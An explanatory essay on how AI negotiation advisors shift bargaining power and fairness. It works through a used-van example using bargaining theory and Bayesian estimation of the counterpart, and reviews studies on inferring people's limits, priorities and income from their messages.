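# How AI Negotiation Advisors Shift Bargaining Power and Fairness Between People

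## Bargaining power and what an AI advisor does

An AI negotiation advisor is a system that helps one person bargain with another. It estimates what the other person wants and will accept, and it suggests offers and replies, while the user decides what to say and what to sign. People already use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude this way when they buy cars, ask for higher salaries or dispute hospital bills. The other person, called the counterpart, may also have an advisor, or may have none and never learn that the user had one. Explaining how this help changes a deal, and whether the deal is still fair, requires a few terms from bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people divide the gains from an agreement.

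### A van and two limits

Suppose a woman is selling a used van and would accept no less than $8,000, and a man would pay up to $12,000 for it. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off than no sale, and the range from $8,000 to $12,000 is the zone of possible agreement. The $4,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. At a price of $10,000, each of them gains $2,000. At $11,000, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer $1,000, so her surplus share is 75 percent.

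A party's reservation price usually comes from their outside option, which is what they get if there is no deal. The seller might keep the van or sell it to a dealer. If a dealer makes her a firm offer of $9,000, her floor rises to $9,000. If the buyer finds an equally good van elsewhere for $11,000, his ceiling for this one becomes $11,000.

Inside the zone, a first offer can act as an anchor, pulling later offers toward it. *Project Deal* (2026), a trial by Claude's developer, Anthropic, provides some evidence on opening prices. AI systems bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. One system asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65; another asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, and nearly all of that difference was associated with their asking prices,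 which were about $26 higher. Because AI systems bargained on both sides, the trial cannot show how strongly a first offer anchors a person. Some of the pattern may also arise because owners of better goods ask for more.

When price is the only issue, every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. Adding a second issue can increase the total gain. Suppose the buyer needs the van by Friday and would pay $600 extra for that, while handing it over early would cost the seller $100 in car hire. Agreeing on Friday raises the surplus from $4,000 to $4,500, and a price of $10,350 gives each of them $2,250. Such increases are called joint gains, and they usually come from trading concessions across several issues. The Program on Negotiation's *Chatbot Negotiations* describes a 2021 pilot in Canada in which Walmart sought joint gains. A chatbot from the company Pactum bargained with 89 suppliers,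 seeking better payment schedules in return for concessions on Walmart's standard right to terminate the contract. It closed deals with 64 percent of them and saved Walmart 1.5 percent on average. The chatbot bargained alone, so its success rate is little evidence of how people with advisors would do, but a person can make the same kind of trade.

People often miss such trades. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which three players swap colored chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, so that the researchers can compute the best possible set of swaps. In an earlier run of the game without AI, groups achieved about 54 percent of the possible gain. One reason was that players preferred cautious one-for-one swaps, which look fair but miss some of the possible gain.

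### What moves the price

Bargaining power is whatever moves the price within the zone of possible agreement. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, measures it by the share of the surplus a party gets, and formal bargaining solutions predict that share exactly from the sources of power. The main sources are outside options, patience, information and skill, and an AI advisor can affect some of these far more easily than others.

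A better outside option helps less often than people expect. If the seller with the dealer's $9,000 offer and her buyer are equally patient and were heading for $10,000 anyway, by Muthoo's reasoning the price stays at $10,000, because the buyer can work out that she would not give up $10,000 to collect $9,000. An offer of $11,000 would raise the price, since he would have to match it. The $9,000 offer does raise the price when talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls, for instance because someone gets fed up and leaves. She would then fall back on the $9,000, so the two are in effect dividing only the $3,000 above it, and an even split gives a price of $10,500.

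An advisor can't create a dealer who wants the van, but it can look for one. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Negotiation and the Web*, noted that shopping programs such as Bargain Finder could already improve a negotiator's best alternative by finding other offers. An advisor can also steer its user away from an empty threat. Muthoo gives the example of an employee who already earns £65,001 and demands a raise because another firm has offered £65,000.

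The side that loses more by waiting has less bargaining power. If the buyer's old van no longer runs and he has deliveries on Monday, he would rather give up nearly all of the surplus today than hold out for a better price next week. Muthoo gives the example of a house worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to the buyer. If both are equally patient, they settle near £60,000, but a desperate buyer facing an unhurried seller pays £69,000. The same split of the surplus would put the van's price at $11,800. Poverty tends to have the same effect, since a poor person usually needs the gain sooner.

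An AI advisor can't change when a negotiator's rent is due, but it can shorten each round of haggling and find ways to profit from the other side's impatience. The Miami Herald's *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results* describes Joel Bachar, a restaurant server who paid a $1,170 balance for an MRI after ChatGPT gave him no way to avoid it. When he recently asked again, the chatbot suggested requesting a discount in return for paying quickly.

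An advisor can help most with information. The buyer and the seller each know their own limit and can only guess at the other's. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows more than the other about something that affects the deal. If the seller learned that the buyer would go to $12,000, she could turn down $10,000 with some confidence. Her advisor can't see that figure directly, but it can use the buyer's messages and the prices of similar vans to build a counterpart model, an estimate of his limit, priorities, patience and likely replies.

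Other facts are known only to the seller, such as whether the van's gearbox slips. As Muthoo explains, this can hurt an honest seller as well as the buyer. The owner of a bad van would also call it a good one, so the buyer discounts whatever she tells him, and the sale of a sound van may fall through. An advisor can tell the buyer which service records to ask for, but it cannot test-drive the van.

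Skill is how a negotiator uses all this, including which number to open with, how to phrase a refusal, and when to concede. Language models readily suggest tactics and wording for these choices. Holly Schroth, a lecturer at the Haas School of Business, put hundreds of questions about salary talks to an early ChatGPT. According to the Program on Negotiation, she found its scripts useful but its salary figures poor, mostly wide ranges that the chatbot labeled "rough estimates". Newer models search the web far more, so their salary figures have probably improved.

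Some tactics need more than good wording. Muthoo describes negotiators who make it hard for themselves to back down, as union leaders do when they encourage their members to expect a certain wage. The tactic strengthens them only if backing down would hurt them. An advisor can write that the buyer's wife will never let him go above $10,000, but the sentence gives him little power if she would readily accept $11,000.

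### Advisor, coach and delegate

An advisor proposes an offer or a reply before the person drafts one, and the person accepts, changes or ignores it. A coach comments on a move that the person has already drafted. A delegate negotiates and closes the deal on the person's behalf. Zhu and colleagues built all three on the same language model, so they differed only in who started a move and who could stop it. Users could read this delegate's reasons but could not veto or edit its actions. When participants were asked which they would want for another game, 44 percent chose the advisor, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach.

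Jackie Davalos owed $22,604 for an emergency room visit, the Miami Herald reported, and the hospital's parent company had agreed to remove only a medication charge. In July 2025 her partner, Walter Kerr, uploaded her records to the chatbot Claude and asked what recourse they had left. He then wrote to the executives, using many of Claude's arguments, and the hospital waived the entire bill. It is hard to know how much the advice contributed. The head of a legal aid center who reviewed a summary of the dispute found that some of the rules Claude relied on apply to insurers and debt collectors rather than hospitals, and the hospital attributed the matter to a clerical error. Kerr recalled that after reading the suggestions he felt for the first time that "we might actually win", so the advice may have helped as much by encouraging him to persist as by strengthening his legal case.

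SlashGear's *Car Buyers Are Turning To ChatGPT* describes a woman who used ChatGPT as a coach by running her messages to a car dealer through it. The chatbot told her that she was losing too much leverage and how to reword the messages. CarEdge sells a delegate for the same market, an AI negotiator that haggles with dealers for the buyer. *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down the price of a car* (Smith, 2025) reports that CarEdge launched it in July 2025 and had more than 2,000 paying customers by September. The company's chief executive claims that it saves them thousands of dollars.

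The boundaries are loose in practice, since one chatbot can suggest an offer and then criticize the user's rewrite of it a minute later. Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt prefer to classify AI by where it sits in a negotiation. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) describes their four positions, which are in front of a negotiator, beside them, behind them, and between the parties. A delegate sits in front, while a neutral intermediary, which hears both sides in confidence and proposes terms, sits between the parties.

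### Software that needed numbers

Negotiation software is much older than chatbots. Gregory Kersten was publishing on such systems by 1985, and in 1996 his project launched INSPIRE, the first negotiation support system on the web. Two users, often in different countries, negotiated with each other, one as a maker of bicycle parts and the other as a bicycle manufacturer. They had to agree on price, delivery, payment and the return of defective parts, with 180 possible deals.

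Before negotiating, each user divided 100 points among the four issues, rated the options within each issue, and then scored several complete packages. INSPIRE used these numbers to calculate what any offer was worth to that user. After two users reached a deal, it checked whether other deals would have suited both of them better and, if so, showed them a few. Kersten and Noronha report that users found weighing the issues fairly easy, rating it 2.8 on a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 7 (extremely difficult).

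INSPIRE left out most of what an advisor now does. It did not ask for reservation prices or outside options, analyze the other side's tactics, or recommend moves. It also gave both parties the same help (two-sided assistance), whereas under one-sided assistance only one party has an advisor. Because INSPIRE had no model of the counterpart, its graphs scored the counterpart's offers by the user's own preferences. When a counterpart gave up something that mattered a lot to her but little to the user, the user's graph showed no concession, or even a step backward. Kersten and Noronha saw this often enough that they added explanations for users.

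A language model doesn't need the buyer to assign points to his preferences. He can write that he needs the van by Monday and hates paperwork. This is easier for him, but it hides the weights that INSPIRE displayed, along with any mistakes in them. In Anthropic's marketplace, where each delegate knew its user only from an interview of under ten minutes, one delegate bought a man the same model of snowboard he already owned. With an advisor instead of a delegate, he would have seen the suggestion before agreeing to anything.

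### Three senses of fairness

Suppose the van sells for $11,500. The seller gets $3,500 of the $4,000 surplus, so the split is lopsided. Calculating the split requires knowing both people's limits. Researchers know these in the laboratory because they assign them, but hardly anyone knows both in a real sale. The measure also takes outside options as given. If the seller had a firm offer of $11,000 from someone else, the surplus would be only $1,000, and the same $11,500 price would split it evenly. A buyer with bad alternatives can therefore get half of the surplus and still pay a lot.

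The fairness of the process is separate from the fairness of the price. It depends on whether each side could speak and be heard, and whether either deceived the other. If the seller got a price of $10,000 by inventing a rival bidder, the split is even but the process was unfair. Advisors raise a new question about process, because the buyer may not know that an advisor is using his messages to estimate his limit.

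The parties also form a sense of how fair the deal is. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) use the term subjective value for the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation. They asked students, members of the public and practitioners what they cared about when they bargained, and the answers fell into feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship. These feelings are a poor guide to how the gains were split. Curhan and colleagues point out that negotiators rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, so a sense of success is often the only feedback they get. For example, a buyer who pays $11,500 after the seller opened at $13,500 remembers taking $2,000 off the price, but rarely knows whether the seller would have taken less.

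Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators with higher aspirations got better results but were less satisfied with them, so an advisor that urges its user to aim high might get them more money but leave them less happy with the deal. People can also be pleased with a gain they know to be unfair. In the Anthropic trial, participants rated deals made by a weaker model as no less fair than those made by a stronger one, although the weaker model got them worse prices. They missed the loss because they had nothing obvious to compare a price with. The models bargained on their behalf, but someone who bargains in person against an advised counterpart would have the same difficulty.

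In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice. Their feelings about the first round predicted whether they wanted to deal with the same counterpart again, but how well they had done in that round did not.

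## How an advisor estimates what the other side wants and will accept

The seller's advisor builds its model of the buyer while she and the buyer are still talking. The model can also cover whether he tends to concede early or hold out. The estimates are most useful as probabilities, because a single figure would hide how uncertain they may be.

### Prices, posts and past offers

Before the buyer writes anything, the advisor can look up what similar vans sell for, which rules out many possible price limits. Information about the buyer himself is harder to find, but language models have made the search easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tests AI agents that search the web for the real person behind pseudonymous posts, starting from a description of the posts that includes facts a model has inferred about the person's career and interests. A seller who has the buyer's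 name and phone number starts with much more identifying information than those agents do.

Offers are evidence too, and negotiation programs were modeling their opponents from offers alone before chatbots were common. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program that finished second in average results at the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where programs bargain with each other over several issues at once. The program estimates the opponent's preferences using only how often each option appears in the opponent's bids. To judge the opponent's bargaining style, it checks whether the second half of the bids contains more distinct bids than the first half, and if so, repeats the check on the second half. An opponent whose bids pass five times began to move only near the end, so the program holds out about as long in the next round. It classifies the remaining opponents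 as conceders if their later bids were more generous and as hardliners if not.

ChargingBoul is a delegate and its opponents were programs, so its ranking is little evidence of how well it would estimate what a person wants. The method suits people who deal with each other repeatedly, such as a company and its regular suppliers, because the program carries its estimate from one round into the next. It needs too much data for a private sale, since passing the check five times takes more than thirty bids and a van buyer may make three or four.

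An advisor can infer some of what it doesn't know from the buyer's messages. If he writes that his old van died on Thursday and that he has deliveries on Monday, he has revealed a lot about how long he can wait, without mentioning a price.

### One offer, worked through

The standard way to combine such evidence is Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior for each possibility, which is its probability before the new evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if that possibility were true. Scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posteriors, the updated probabilities.

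Suppose the seller's advisor thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $9,000, $10,500 or $12,000, and the buyer opens at $8,500. That opening would leave a buyer with a $9,000 limit only $500 of room, so the advisor estimates a 0.1 likelihood that such a buyer would open there. It estimates 0.3 for a buyer with a $10,500 limit and 0.6 for one with a $12,000 limit.

| Buyer's limit | Prior | Likelihood of an $8,500 opening | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
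|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| $10,500 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.3 |
| $12,000 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.6 |

The products add up to 0.333, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. That column matches the likelihoods only because the three limits started out equally likely and the likelihoods add up to 1. The average estimate of the buyer's limit has risen from $10,500 to $11,250, and the chance that he could pay at least $10,500 has risen from 67 to 90 percent.

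The advisor can now suggest a move, such as countering at $11,500 instead of settling quickly at $10,000. How much the seller gains depends on the rest of the bargaining, since a buyer who could pay $11,000 may still refuse to. If the buyer replies with $9,200, the advisor uses the posterior as its new prior and repeats the calculation.

Real models consider more than three possible limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a test of AI bargaining agents, a simulated shopper's limit for rice is equally likely to fall anywhere between $2.10 and $3.00. The arithmetic stays easy, but the likelihoods are hard to get. The advisor has to estimate figures such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from a theory of how people bargain, from records of past negotiations, or from a language model's judgment.

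### From sentences to probabilities

An advisor can put a numerical offer straight into a formula, but it first has to convert a remark that the delivery date matters and the tires don't into a form the formula can use. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, use a language model to reduce each message to a target, such as an issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance toward it, such as "prefer" or "oppose".

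The program keeps a list of hypotheses about how the counterpart weighs the issues, and it assumes that people mention an issue in proportion to its weight. A message stressing delivery therefore has a likelihood of 0.5 under a hypothesis that gives delivery half of the total weight, and 0.1 under one that gives it a tenth. The program also assumes that the counterpart starts out demanding and concedes over time, so a hypothesis loses probability if it implies that the counterpart's latest offer is far too good or too bad for the counterpart at that stage. The program multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihoods of the message and the offer to get the posterior.

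The researchers tested this in 500 simulated negotiations among six parties over a sports facility, with five issues to settle. The mean squared error between each option's estimated and true value for a party was 159 using offers and language together and 189 using offers alone, or a typical miss of about 12.6 points instead of 13.7. Asking the language model directly for the values, without the Bayesian calculation, gave 163. So language helped, but the Bayesian calculation added little accuracy on average beyond what the model could already do. For the mayor's preferences, the combined method did worse than offers alone, with an error of 159 against 112.

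All six parties were AI agents, so the procedure is more likely than the error figures to apply to an advisor for people. The method estimates a party's priorities but not its limit. An advisor built this way could tell the seller that the buyer cares more about Friday than about the tires, but not that $10,500 is the most he would pay.

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) uses conversations between people from the CaSiNo dataset, in which pairs of participants divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each participant privately ranks the three items, so there are six possible rankings for the counterpart. A language model scores how well the conversation so far fits each ranking, and a Bayesian step turns the scores into probabilities. For every possible division of the packages, the program adds the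 value to its own side and its estimate of the value to the counterpart, then uses these totals to decide whether to accept an offer or propose another division.

Cui and Lin graded the probabilities with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the correct ranking, 0 for the other five) and averages the results. Perfect confidence in the right answer scores 0, and giving all six rankings equal odds scores 0.139. Over 1,054 turns from 150 conversations, the Bayesian procedure scored 0.085. The researchers also prompted a much larger language model five times per turn and counted its answers as votes. It scored 0.194, worse than equal odds, which mostly reflects misplaced confidence.

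The full procedure samples its scores repeatedly, so Cui and Lin distilled it by training a single model to imitate its output. For each reply, the distilled model writes its six probabilities next to the message, where anyone can inspect them. Its Brier score was 0.114, and its top-ranked guess was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for chance. But its average confidence was 73 percent, so a user who took its probabilities literally would trust them too much.

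Writing down the probabilities makes it possible to check whether the model's moves follow from them, and often they did not. The distilled model gave the correct ranking the highest probability in 116 of the 181 turns that involved a decision, but in 67 of those 116 it did not choose the best move according to its own probabilities. In one conversation, it had the ranking right and still turned down a deal that both the human negotiator and the Bayesian procedure accepted. When Cui and Lin overwrote the probabilities before the model chose its move, inserting the correct ranking changed the move on 1.5 percent of turns, and inserting a false one changed it on 1.8 percent. An advisor may therefore show its user an accurate estimate that has almost nothing to do with the offer it suggests.

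### A simulated buyer with a known limit

In a real sale, hardly anyone could check an advisor's estimate of the most a buyer would pay. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, avoids this problem with a test called *TERMS-Bench* (2026), in which language models haggle over one price with a simulated buyer or seller.

The simulated counterpart has a hidden type made up of its limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas use the type to decide when it accepts, what it counters with and when it walks away, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. Some versions of the counterpart let their stance show in their wording, while others use flat wording or apply heavy pressure. In every round, the model under test must report its current estimate of the type along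 with its offer. The researchers score the limit estimate by the size of its error relative to the range of possible prices, the urgency estimate by the size of its error on the 0 to 1 scale, and the stance estimate by a Brier score. The overall error is the average of the three.

Nine of the stronger models misjudged the other side's limit by 11 to 13 percent of the price range, and the older GPT-4o-mini misjudged it by 21.5 percent. If van prices could run from $5,000 to $15,000, a 12 percent error would be $1,200, nearly a third of the $4,000 surplus. Stance was harder to estimate, and the nine models identified it correctly 42 to 46 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest error on urgency even though it got by far the worst deals, so a low error there may come from cautious guesses near the middle of the scale.

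The estimates also failed to improve during the conversation, with every frontier model's error staying flat or growing over ten rounds. The simulated counterpart's offers carried information, just as each new offer in the van example should, on average, tell the seller more about the buyer. So someone who pastes each new message into a chatbot and asks again what the buyer will pay can't assume that the fifth answer is better than the first.

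The tested models were delegates, but they had to make the same inference an advisor makes for a person. Their accuracy carries over less well, because a counterpart that follows formulas is more regular than a human. Nobody knows how accurate the same models would be with real buyers. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

### What writing reveals about a person

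A buyer's limit depends partly on how much money he has, so an advisor might also try to infer his circumstances from his writing. Language models are good at some of this. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model infer eight traits, including age, income, occupation and education, from the posts of invented users. It was right 86.7 percent of the time, counting a guess as correct if it fell in the right income bracket or age range. It reached 84.6 percent on 208 real Reddit users, for whom the researchers could check only age and sex. The posts it cited as evidence made up about 3 percent of a typical user's history, so a few remarks about rent or deadlines can be enough.

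Results for real people's finances are weaker. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographics outright and had a language model infer those demographics from the remaining messages. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers for a group that were right with the share of the group's members it found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It scored 0.56 for household income, which the researchers had for 212 Indian volunteers. Inferring income from the same people's Google searches gave a score of 0.62.

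*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) also found that human judges and language models both struggled to guess people's income, in this case from the ads they had been shown. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 80.4 percent of the demographic and socioeconomic details it inferred, and for over 90 percent of guesses about marital status and parenthood. Those figures cover only the details the model tried to infer, in conversations about unusually personal matters. So income, the trait that would help a seller most, is one of the hardest to infer. Even a correct income would not determine a buyer's limit, because a well-paid buyer who can get a cheap van elsewhere may stop at $9,000.

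The other side's style is no easier to estimate. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot hold 20 short guided conversations with each of 33 people and then estimate five broad personality traits. The estimates correlated with a standard questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58, so they accounted for at most about a third of the variation in the questionnaire scores. The chatbot could ask about anything, so it had more evidence than an advisor reading a van buyer's messages, which are mostly about the van.

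In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) estimated buyers' willingness to pay directly, without first inferring their traits. They gave an AI buyer a description of a customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, and had it discuss headphones with an AI seller. Each description corresponded to a spending limit between $50 and $500, which the buyer's instructions did not state. Another model then estimated the limit from the conversation. On average, its estimate rose by a dollar for every extra dollar in the assigned limit, with a mean error of $48. Removing every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts hardly changed this, because the buyer's questions, such as those about battery life or lossless sound, were informative enough. When the buyer instead had only a dollar budget to keep secret, the estimates rose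 by just 21 cents per dollar.

These results are less alarming for people than they look, because the researchers decided that a graduate student would pay $50, and the same language model played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. The estimates show that the model's idea of a thrifty student matches the researchers' idea, but they may not match what real students would pay. Still, a real shopper's questions can probably reveal a budget he never mentions.

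### Bluffs, short talks and stereotypes

Negotiators have reasons to mislead each other, unlike most people writing to ChatGPT or posting on Reddit. Suppose the buyer, after his $8,500 opening, writes that $9,000 is all he has. An advisor that takes people at their word might assume a 90 percent chance that he would write this if his limit is $9,000 and a 10 percent chance if it is higher. The probability that his limit is $9,000 then rises from 10 to 50 percent. If the advisor instead assumes that half of the buyers with more money would write the same thing, the probability rises only to 17 percent. If every buyer would write it, the probability stays at 10 percent.

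In their method, Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful. They suggest that a later version could give someone's words less weight when they conflict with the offers, for example if the buyer who said he had only $9,000 later bid $9,400. But a more suspicious advisor would also hurt honest people. If a buyer truly has only $9,000 and says so, the seller's advisor may tell her not to believe him, and he may never learn why she won't lower her price.

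The advisor has little evidence at the start, when the seller has to answer the opening offer. Cui and Lin's distilled model scored 0.146 on the first turn of a conversation, slightly worse than giving every possibility equal odds. They also tried the textbook update, in which the program scores only the newest message and multiplies the result into its running estimate. This did worse than equal odds at every setting they tried, and it got worse as the conversation went on. A single message in a real conversation is often too ambiguous to score alone, so the version that worked had the model consider the whole conversation each time.

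With so little information, a language model's estimate depends mostly on its priors, which include stereotypes. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study treated technical questions as a sign that someone was a man and fluent English as a sign that they were American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani volunteers as living elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Average accuracy doesn't show that the mistakes fall mainly on people who don't fit the stereotypes.

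An address can have a similar effect. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models descriptions of patients with the same symptoms but different ZIP codes. Gemini Flash's answers shifted with the income level that the ZIP code implied, even for neighborhoods with no national reputation. Answers from Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini did not change with the ZIP code, but they did change when the patient's economic status was stated.

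A prior like this can outweigh the buyer's own behavior. Suppose he lives in a poor neighborhood, and the advisor therefore starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three limits instead of a third each. After the same $8,500 opening, the estimated chance that he could pay $12,000 is 29 percent instead of 60. The seller may then settle for less than she could have gotten. If a buyer with an ordinary income lives in a rich neighborhood, the seller will hold out for money he doesn't have. He could correct the mistake in one sentence if he knew the advisor had used his address, but he couldn't learn that from the seller's messages.

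## What better information is worth in bargaining theory

A seller gains from an estimate of the buyer's limit only by acting on it, and how much she gains depends on how the two bargain. Economists have worked out the gain for several simple kinds of bargaining. A perfect estimate lets the seller take the whole surplus if she can make one final offer, but it earns her nothing if the buyer makes the final offer.

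### The even split

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then set conditions that their agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both of them, and two people in identical positions should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a long list, they should still choose it after other deals are removed. Their choice should not depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. Only the deal with the largest product of the two gains meets all these conditions.

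For the van, the product of the two sides' gains over no deal is 4 million at $10,000 and 3 million at $11,000. When they can pay each other money, Nash's solution gives each side the same gain.

Suppose the buyer's advisor finds an equally good van for $11,000. The buyer's limit falls to $11,000, the surplus shrinks to $3,000, and an even split now puts the price at $9,500. The search saves him $500, even though the advisor has learned nothing about the seller. But by Muthoo's reasoning about the dealer's $9,000 offer, the other van lowers the price only if the talks might break down for reasons neither side controls.

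Nash's bargainers also know everything about each other, so the seller would know about the other van. A real buyer has to convince her that it exists, and a link to the listing would do that better than a well-written claim.

Full knowledge is even more useful when there are several things to trade. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and barter small possessions. Jack's pen is worth 10 points to Bill and 1 to Jack. In the solution, Jack trades his pen, toy and knife for Bill's book, whip, ball and bat, which leaves Bill 12 points better off on his own scale and Jack 5 points better off on his. They could hardly find that swap without each knowing how much the other valued the items. An advisor that estimates a counterpart's priorities tries to supply the knowledge that Nash assumed the bargainers had.

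### Who can afford to wait

Nash left out the haggling itself. In the game that Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analyzed, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and every refusal costs time. A discount factor describes each player's patience, as the fraction of a gain's value that survives one round of delay. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, $100 in the next round is as good as $90 now. If d1 is the discount factor of the player who opens and d2 that of the other player, the opener's share is

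(1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

The formula follows from each player offering the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the opener's share when she proposes, and y the other player's share when he proposes. She must leave him what y would be worth to him after a round's delay, so x = 1 − d2 × y. He must do the same for her, so y = 1 − d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the formula.

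If the seller makes the first offer and both discount factors are 0.9, her share is 0.1/0.19, or 53 percent, and the price is $10,105. If the buyer's old van has died, lowering his factor to 0.8, her share rises to 0.2/0.28, or 71 percent, and the price to $10,857.

If she doesn't know about the dead van and asks for $10,105, he accepts at once and she never learns that she could have gotten $752 more. The opposite mistake costs her less. If she asks a patient buyer for $10,857, he refuses and makes an offer one round later that gives her $1,895 of the surplus. That is worth $1,705 to her now, $400 less than she could have had. So she should ask for the higher price if she thinks he is more than about 35 percent likely to be impatient, assuming that a refusal would show her that he is patient. An advisor that notices a remark about Monday's deliveries can easily raise her estimate above that.

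Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round. If the opener's cost is even slightly lower than the other player's, the opener gets the whole surplus. A seller who opens and loses $10 a round would get all $4,000 when bargaining with a buyer who loses $11. Real haggling is surely less extreme, but the result shows how much can depend on a small difference in the cost of waiting.

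Knowing a counterpart's patience mostly moves money from one side to the other. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that two people who know each other's limits and are unsure only about patience can always agree at once on some price in between.

Tests with AI delegates roughly follow this logic. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggled over an item. When each knew the other's limit, the seller's share of the surplus stayed about the same as the seller's costs changed, as Rubinstein's formula predicts. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly shifted the price. Telling the buyer's agent the seller's cost shrank the seller's advantage from making the first offer, unless the surplus was large.

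Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between newer models. The patience levels written into the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their design could explain. These results suggest that an advisor built on such a model could reason sensibly about its user's patience, but they are not evidence about how people bargain. Liang and Xu add that a company can instruct its delegate to act more patient than the company is. A person with an advisor can try the same bluff, but has to wait through the delay themselves.

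### One final offer

Suppose the seller makes one offer, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. Her advisor starts with the three equally likely buyer limits of $9,000, $10,500 and $12,000. A price of $9,000 always sells and earns her $1,000. A price of $10,500 sells two times in three and earns $2,500 per sale, or $1,667 on average. A price of $12,000 sells one time in three and earns $1,333 on average. Her best price is therefore $10,500, but it loses her a buyer whose limit is $9,000, even though selling at $9,000 would be better for her than not selling.

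After the buyer opens at $8,500, the advisor updates the chances of the three limits to 10, 30 and 60 percent. The expected gains from the three prices become $1,000, $2,250 and $2,400, so the seller should now ask for $12,000.

Most of the increase from $1,667 to $2,400 comes from having met a buyer who can probably pay a lot, not from the advisor. If the seller had ignored his opening and asked for $10,500 anyway, she would expect $2,250 from him, so the inference is worth $150 to her. The buyer loses far more. At $10,500 he had a 60 percent chance of keeping $1,500, an expected gain of $900, but at $12,000 he keeps nothing. There is also a 30 percent chance that his limit is $10,500, in which case the higher price prevents a sale that would have gone through.

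According to the advisor's figures, a third of all buyers open at $8,500. Among the other buyers, the probabilities of the three limits become 45, 35 and 20 percent, and $10,500 is still the best price. Averaging over all buyers gives these results.

| What the seller knows | Price she asks | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three possible limits | $10,500 | $1,667 | $500 | $2,167 |
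| Whether the buyer opened at $8,500 | $12,000 if he did, otherwise $10,500 | $1,717 | $200 | $1,917 |
| The buyer's exact limit | His limit | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |

With perfect information, every sale happens and the total gain is as large as possible, but the seller takes all of it. Information can therefore make bargaining more efficient and the split more unequal. The buyer who values the van at $9,000 now gets it, but he pays the full $9,000.

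The middle row is closer to what an advisor can do today, and it has the lowest total. The seller's hint earns her $50 a van on average and costs buyers $300. These figures depend on the likelihoods, and a hint that exposed the poorest buyers instead of the richest could raise the total. But a somewhat better estimate isn't guaranteed to benefit anyone except the person who has it.

### The power to stop bargaining

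This assumes that the buyer believes the offer is final, and few private sellers could convince him of that. He knows that if he refuses $12,000, the seller would still rather sell for less than keep the van. Ausubel and colleagues describe what happens when only the seller names prices but cannot commit to stop lowering them.

Suppose everyone's discount factor is 0.9 and buyers expect the seller to come down to $9,000 eventually. The $10,500 buyer could gain $1,500 by waiting a round for that price. That gain is worth $1,350 to him now, so he will pay at most $9,150. The $12,000 buyer expects the next price to be $9,150, so by the same reasoning he will pay at most $9,435. The seller's best plan is to ask $9,435, then $9,150, then $9,000. This plan earns her about $1,093 on average, well below the $1,667 she would get from a single final offer of $10,500 with no information about the buyer.

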